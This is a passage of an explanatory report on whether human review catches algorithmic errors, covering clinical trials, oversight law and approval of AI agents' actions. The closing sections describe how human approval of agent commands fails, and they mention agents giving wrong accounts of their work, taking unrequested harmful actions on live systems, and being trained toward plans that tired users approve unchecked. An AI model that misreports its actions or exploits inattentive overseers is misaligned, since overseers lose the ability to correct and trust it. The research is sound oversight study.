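| Diagnostic errors | 35% of visits | 29% of visits |
| Treatment errors | 57% of visits | 49% of visits |

The raters saw only the notes, so clinicians who wrote fuller notes may have appeared to give better care. Errors in recording the patient's history fell most, by 32%. Raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study, and its authors included staff from OpenAI and Penda.

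Getting clinicians to act on the advice took a lot of work. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them to clinicians. Researchers who watched clinicians at work found that the alerts often arrived too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

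Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The confidence intervals overlap, but the estimates suggest that how an organisation introduces a model can matter a great deal. A test on written cases would not have revealed the delays or the late notes.

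### Did the patients do better?

In the first Penda study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a larger test of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

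Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. These raw rates are hard to compare because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the group with the tool and only 24 to the other. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The interval around this estimate runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

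Because failures were rare, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. If the tool prevented a fifth of failures, reducing the rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need roughly 35,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more to account for similarities among patients who saw the same clinician.

Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasises this result in its title. But more specific measures showed no significant difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it. Better ratings of the notes may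 therefore overstate the improvement in care.

The clinicians also often rejected good advice. In 1,000 cases with a red alert, experts judged 92% of the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Some clinicians may have known something about the patient that wasn't in the notes, but these figures suggest that underreliance is also common among professionals treating real patients.

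A tool can still matter a great deal in a few cases. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case can't show that the tool helps patients overall, but a trial of a few thousand patients could easily miss a benefit from rare cases like this.

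The trial began four days after the first study ended. If the trial's researchers assigned clinicians to new groups, some clinicians in the group without the tool would already have used it for months. Anything they had learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

These trials show that results depend on how clinicians use a model, but they provide little evidence of how much newer models have changed the comparison. The diagnosis, management and Penda trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The Penda studies also never let the model decide alone, so they could measure only augmentation. A stronger model might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it. Penda judged quick replies more important than the better answers of slower reasoning models, which is partly why it chose GPT-4o.

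### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Working with AI may also change how well people do without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

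| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The later patients were younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

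The researchers couldn't adjust for everything. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free appointments for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer growths for reasons the records didn't show, since the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

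The results with the AI on suggest that something else may also have changed. In an earlier randomised trial, this device raised the detection rate by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with the AI on was only 25.3%. Either the doctors did worse even with the AI's help, or the later patients or working conditions were different.

The drop was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. This accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop at the centres with the highest rates could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

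It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost the same in both periods. Doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused without it. Doctors might regain their concentration soon after the AI is removed, but they would need retraining to recover lost skill.

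Other evidence suggests that people can learn from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". At Penda, the share of visits where the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts, and the Penda study did not test how they would do without the tool.

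### How one case's advice affects the next

A person's response to advice depends partly on the advice they have already seen. They may stop checking after many correct answers, or start ignoring alerts after many false alarms. If they find out what happened in each case, they may learn when the algorithm is reliable. Their unaided decisions can change too, because they may learn from the advice or get out of practice.

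Wang and Baiocchi propose that trials measure four effects. The table gives invented results for four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial.

| Advice so far | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in month six | 78% |
| In every month, including month six | 75% |
| In months one to five, but not month six | 66% |

The *global effect* is the difference between doctors who always had advice and those who never did, here a gain of 5 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The *immediate effect* is the gain of 8 points for doctors seeing advice for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the difference between doctors who are used to the advice and those who have just received it, here a loss of 3 points. The *skilling effect* is the difference between doctors who have just lost the advice and those who never had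 it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which would be evidence of deskilling. A gain would mean that the doctors had learned something they could use alone.

A trial that measured only the global effect would report a gain of 5 points and miss both losses. The separate effects can also help an organisation decide what to change. If advice becomes less helpful over time, refresher training might help, or the system could show advice only in cases where people need it. The figures alone can't show whether people had begun to trust the advice too much or to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them. If advice does harm at first but people improve with use, they should practise with it before using it on real cases.

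Many trials can't separate these effects because they randomize whether to show the advice in each case. Each doctor sees advice in some cases and not in others, so even when she decides unaided, she has been using the algorithm in other cases. The Polish figures show how misleading this could be. After AI was introduced, the rate was 2.9 points higher on days with it than on days without it. But if AI caused the entire drop in unaided performance, introducing it lowered the rate by 3.1 points even on days with AI, from 28.4% to 25.3%.

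Randomising by case can also make advice look less useful than it is. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. If the algorithm is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, each extra percentage point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.6 points, because 80% of the added agreement corrects an error and 20% creates one. Suppose advice raises agreement by 10 points at first and by another 20 once people are fully used to it. Giving advice in every case would then eventually raise accuracy by 18 points. A trial that gives advice in half the cases would build only half the habit, so it would show a gain of 12 points. If people instead grow tired of false alarms, the same kind of trial would make advice look better than it is.

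The bail trial in Dane County also randomised cases. According to Wang and Baiocchi, an earlier analysis found no sign that one case affected the next, but its researchers acknowledged their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. Agweyu and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning each clinician to work either with or without the tool throughout the trial.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to measure all four effects. One group always receives advice and a second never does. People in a third group start without advice and gain it at different times, while people in a fourth start with it and lose it at different times. In each period, researchers can compare people with each of the four histories in the table.

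However, such a trial needs many people. In simulations where people gradually came to agree with the algorithm more, the new design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising by case, even when earlier advice had a strong influence. When the influence was weak, it needed almost 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89. A smaller organisation could assign each person to advice or no advice for the whole trial, which would measure the global effect but not the other three.

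The proposal also assumes that colleagues don't influence one another and that the algorithm stays the same. If doctors discuss the tool with each other, researchers may have to randomise whole clinics instead. Language models are harder to study because they can change during a trial, and their answers depend on what each user asks.

### Testing a system locally

An organisation can learn more from its own cases than from a published average. Before introducing a system, it should find out how well its staff and the algorithm each perform alone and how well they perform together. It could begin by running the algorithm without showing staff its advice, as Penda did. This allows the two to be compared on the same cases, provided that someone later establishes the right answers. It could then show the advice to a randomly chosen group of staff to measure how well they perform with it.

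Small tests can mislead. Suppose staff review 1,000 of the algorithm's decisions and make 60 helpful overrides and 40 harmful ones. The net gain is 20 correct decisions, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. A test with several thousand cases would give a clearer answer.

If the algorithm rarely makes mistakes, the organisation will also have to plant some. With a 1% error rate, it would need about 9,000 cases to find enough natural errors to measure the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. Planting 100 errors among 5,000 past cases would give a similar estimate while keeping errors fairly rare. The planted errors should include the kinds that would do most harm. A missed error in a past case can't hurt anyone, though staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. The organisation should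 also count how many correct answers staff change to wrong ones, since the earlier calculation shows that this can matter more than the number of errors they catch.

It should then repeat the test after a few months of use, including some cases without the algorithm to check whether staff have become worse at working without it. Introducing the system to some teams later than others would provide the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Follow-up has to last long enough for the important outcomes to appear, which took two years in the MASAI breast-screening trial.

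A new version of the model needs another test, even if it is more accurate, because staff may catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and staff have learned to recognise and correct 70 of them. If staff never change a correct answer to a wrong one, 97% of final decisions are correct. The new model makes only 70 errors, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and staff correct 20. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the accuracy of the final decisions falls from 97% to 95%. Testing the new model alone would not reveal this fall, so staff need to take part in the test.

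## Does requiring a human reviewer protect people?

Most laws on human oversight require that a person can review or override an automated decision, but few require anyone to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Such a law can protect people if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the result. Otherwise, it may only make a faulty system look safe.

### European and British rules

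The European Union's AI Act contains a detailed requirement. The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14* covers high-risk systems, including many that organisations use for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
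- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in a statute. Article 14 of the Act requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias. That may not be enough, since training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from planted errors.

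*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hiring system has an override button and a manual page about automation bias, but finding out whether recruiters reject the system's bad recommendations would take an experiment.

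For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 has a stricter rule: at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But police and border agencies are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match by these agencies could lead to an arrest.

None of this applies yet. After the 2026 amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

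Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. In the first two cases, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

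The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, which a woman had challenged after a lender refused her a loan. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

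In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it instead.

The United Kingdom changed its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by having someone merely sign off on decisions. But the act also lets organisations automate more kinds of decision, provided people can learn about the decision, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

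### California's corroboration rule

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and requires a human reviewer to find support for the software's output.

According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on the system must also have a person corroborate the output, using either the information behind it or other material such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom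 to contact.

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must provide their own evidence. The National Law Review's account suggests a weaker duty, which the data behind the output may be enough to meet. Suppose a warehouse's software reports that a worker was idle for 40 minutes, when her scanner had broken. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find 40 minutes without a scan, which seems to confirm the report. He would learn about the fault only by asking the worker or a colleague.

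Employers may also dispute whether they relied "primarily" on a system or treated it as one factor among several. The law is narrower than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

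He also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudsters. The agency can tell its critics that a caseworker makes every decision. When a family wrongly loses its payments, the supplier and the agency's managers can blame the caseworker, who may have had five minutes for the file and no way to check the software's flag.

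Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for a particular kind of decision and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. If staff couldn't catch the algorithm's errors in a trial, the agency would have to improve the algorithm, give staff a different role or do without the algorithm.

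Human oversight sometimes works. Colorado's child-protection teams, for example, seem to have used their risk score well. But that evidence came from a randomised trial, the kind of test Green wants agencies to run before they rely on human review.

A stronger objection is that his rule is too lenient on the existing process. Agencies rarely have to prove that unaided staff decide well, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than a simple points score. Delaying a useful tool for several years also harms people. An agency could reduce the delay by introducing the tool to some teams before others and measuring the results, but it would then be using the tool on real people before it had the evidence.

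### Reasons to require a person anyway

Other defences of human review don't depend on accuracy. In a press release from the California State Senate, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's federation of labour unions, argued that SB 947 would protect "the dignity of work." On one reading, firing a worker by software wrongs her even if the software's assessment is correct, because nobody has considered her situation. But a manager who confirms the dismissal without reading the file hasn't considered it either.

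People also need to be heard when they contest a decision, even if most decisions are correct. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A reviewer who sees only a score and a file lacks several ways to find out that something is wrong.

Accountability is another reason to require a human reviewer, but naming a junior employee as the decision-maker can shift blame in the way Green describes. A law could avoid this by holding the agency's leaders responsible for the system's error rate and the employee responsible only for what she could reasonably have checked.

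The power to stop a system is valuable even if a reviewer's overrides in ordinary cases do no good. Suppose a software update makes a benefits system reject every claim from people with two surnames. An official who notices and halts the system could prevent thousands of errors. But to notice the problem, she would need to watch refusal rates across all claims, not just her own files.

These reasons are compatible with Green's proposal if agencies choose suitable tests. To justify human review as a way to correct mistakes, an agency could measure how many people who contest a decision reach a reviewer, how long they wait, and how often the reviewer reverses wrong decisions. A reviewer might do well on all three measures without improving average accuracy.

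### Poland's jobseekers and Spain's VioGén

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a computer questionnaire. The profile determined what help people could get, and those with the third profile could get very little. Counsellors could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Counsellors' reasons for leaving profiles unchanged included lack of time, fear of their superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

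Poland's government abandoned the scheme in 2019 after a court ruling, not as a result of human review. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it in 2018 because the rules on what data to collect were in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer answers a series of questions, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level but can't lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases.

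A low override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also seldom override it. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, and two reviewers each override it 5% of the time. One overrides exactly the 500 wrong answers, while the other overrides 500 cases at random, fixing about 25 errors and spoiling about 475 correct answers.

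The override rate does set an upper limit on how many errors the reviewers could have corrected:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ system's error rate

The table applies this to the two systems. Their true error rates are unknown, so it tries three.

| If the system is wrong in | Most errors Polish counsellors could have corrected | Most errors Spanish officers could have corrected |
|---|---|---|
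| 5% of cases | 12% | 100% |
| 10% of cases | 6% | 50% |
| 20% of cases | 3% | 25% |

The Polish figure is therefore much stronger evidence. A short questionnaire is unlikely to assess people's need for help correctly more than 99% of the time, so counsellors probably left most of its mistakes uncorrected. The Spanish figure could reflect good review if VioGén were right in about 95% of cases, or poor review if it were much less accurate. Officers also can't lower a risk level, so they can't correct one that is too high.

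Even the Polish override rate may miss some human influence. A counsellor who enters a jobseeker's answers can change the profile by recording an answer differently, and the records will not show this as an override.

### Better evidence of rubber-stamping

An agency could test whether review is nominal by giving experienced staff a sample of old files without the system's answers. Suppose they disagree with the system in 20% of cases, but staff who saw its answers overrode it in only 1%. This would show that seeing the answers strongly affected reviewers' judgement. The agency would need to know the correct outcomes to tell whether that influence was good or bad.

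An evaluation of human review could also check whether reviewers override the system more often when it gets worse. During the software fault in Allegheny County, child-protection workers often acted on risks that the displayed score understated, which they could not have done by simply following the score. Evaluators can get similar evidence by planting errors instead of waiting for a real fault.

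*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after they have used a system for some time. In Spatola's own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people then missed even obvious errors.

The legal question may need to differ from the agency's. The outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on how strongly lenders relied on the score, not on whether the score was right. A lender that always follows a highly accurate score may make few mistakes and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. A very low override rate is therefore relevant evidence for the legal question, although it can't show whether the reviewers protected anyone from error.

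### Approving an AI agent's actions

Developers now ask users to oversee *AI agents*, systems that carry out a series of actions such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Many agents pause to request approval before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that as agents carry out longer series of actions, people can't approve every one.

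Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. Rejecting a plan also doesn't show that the user found something dangerous in it, because she may have wanted the work done differently.

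Anthropic also ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. They then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated classifier that approves or blocks each action. The published totals imply these results:

| | Tester approved | Tester rejected |
|---|---|---|
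| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share caught to 89.6%. It would also have interrupted the testers at every step.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have cared less because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code.

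This was the developer's own study, published to support making the classifier the default. The comparison counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocked safe ones. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found harm comparable to damage to a live database, which users had not explicitly requested, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. These sessions were not a random sample, and users who chose the classifier may have given their agents different work.

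Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They might pay more attention to those changes if they had fewer requests to review, but the 17% catch rate early in a session suggests fewer requests won't be enough.

### Does the agent weaken its overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents are much harder to oversee than systems that make one prediction. A judge can consider a single risk score, but someone overseeing an agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the results of earlier steps, often while trying to finish her own work. The agent's account of what it did may also be wrong.

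They argue that oversight also "degrades the overseer", because people who use automation heavily lose the attention and skills needed to check it. The evidence on deskilling is still weak, and much of the research they cite concerns chatbots or older forms of automation. Their claim about agents is therefore a reasonable but not yet well-tested prediction.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect later versions of the agent. Suppose a developer trains an agent to produce plans that users approve. If tired users approve short, confident plans without checking them, training will favour such plans, even when a longer one would have revealed a risk. Users of the next version will then find mistakes harder to notice.

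One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. But people could still adapt by learning which actions need attention, and the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users already treat some requests differently.

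The researchers suggest several signs that review is failing:

- Users take less time over each request, but approve just as many.
- Review time doesn't increase when the agent's actions become more complex.
- Users disagree with the agent less often as a session continues.
- Users stop asking for more information when more is at stake.

Each sign could have an innocent explanation, such as a user becoming more skilled. Planted errors would help distinguish skill from inattention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use this monitoring to judge the performance of workers, who might then change their behaviour to score well. For example, someone whose employer tracks review time could leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

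### Which findings about predictions may not apply

In experiments on risk scores and diagnoses, people missed rare errors when the system was usually right. That finding probably carries over to agents, but others may not.

Rejecting a safe action usually wastes only some time, because the agent can explain the action or try another way. The rule that more than half of overrides must be right is therefore too strict. If running a harmful command is 1,000 times as bad as a needless interruption, a user should reject any command with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm.

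Risks also add up over a long task. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, a task with 500 actions has about a 39% chance of causing it at least once. Harm may also come from a combination of actions that each look safe, such as copying a customer list into a folder and later making the folder public. Measuring how well people judge separate actions would miss such harm.

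The user may also have more useful private information than a judge or radiologist. She knows what she wanted the agent to do, so she can recognise that a plan solves the wrong problem even if she can't read the code. This may make people better at reviewing plans than commands, but a plan can't include everything the agent will later do.

In some prediction experiments, it helped to have people answer before they saw the machine's advice. This is impractical when an agent issues hundreds of small commands. Users could instead set limits before the agent starts, such as forbidding it to delete files or send anything outside the company. Software can enforce these limits on every action, even when the user is tired.

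Some actions are also easier to undo than a decision to detain someone. For example, an agent can edit a copy of a file, and the user can inspect the result before replacing the original. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends placing human checkpoints according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. But an agent's record on reversible work may not predict how well it handles irreversible work, so a firm shouldn't let an agent make payments unchecked just because it has edited thousands of documents safely.
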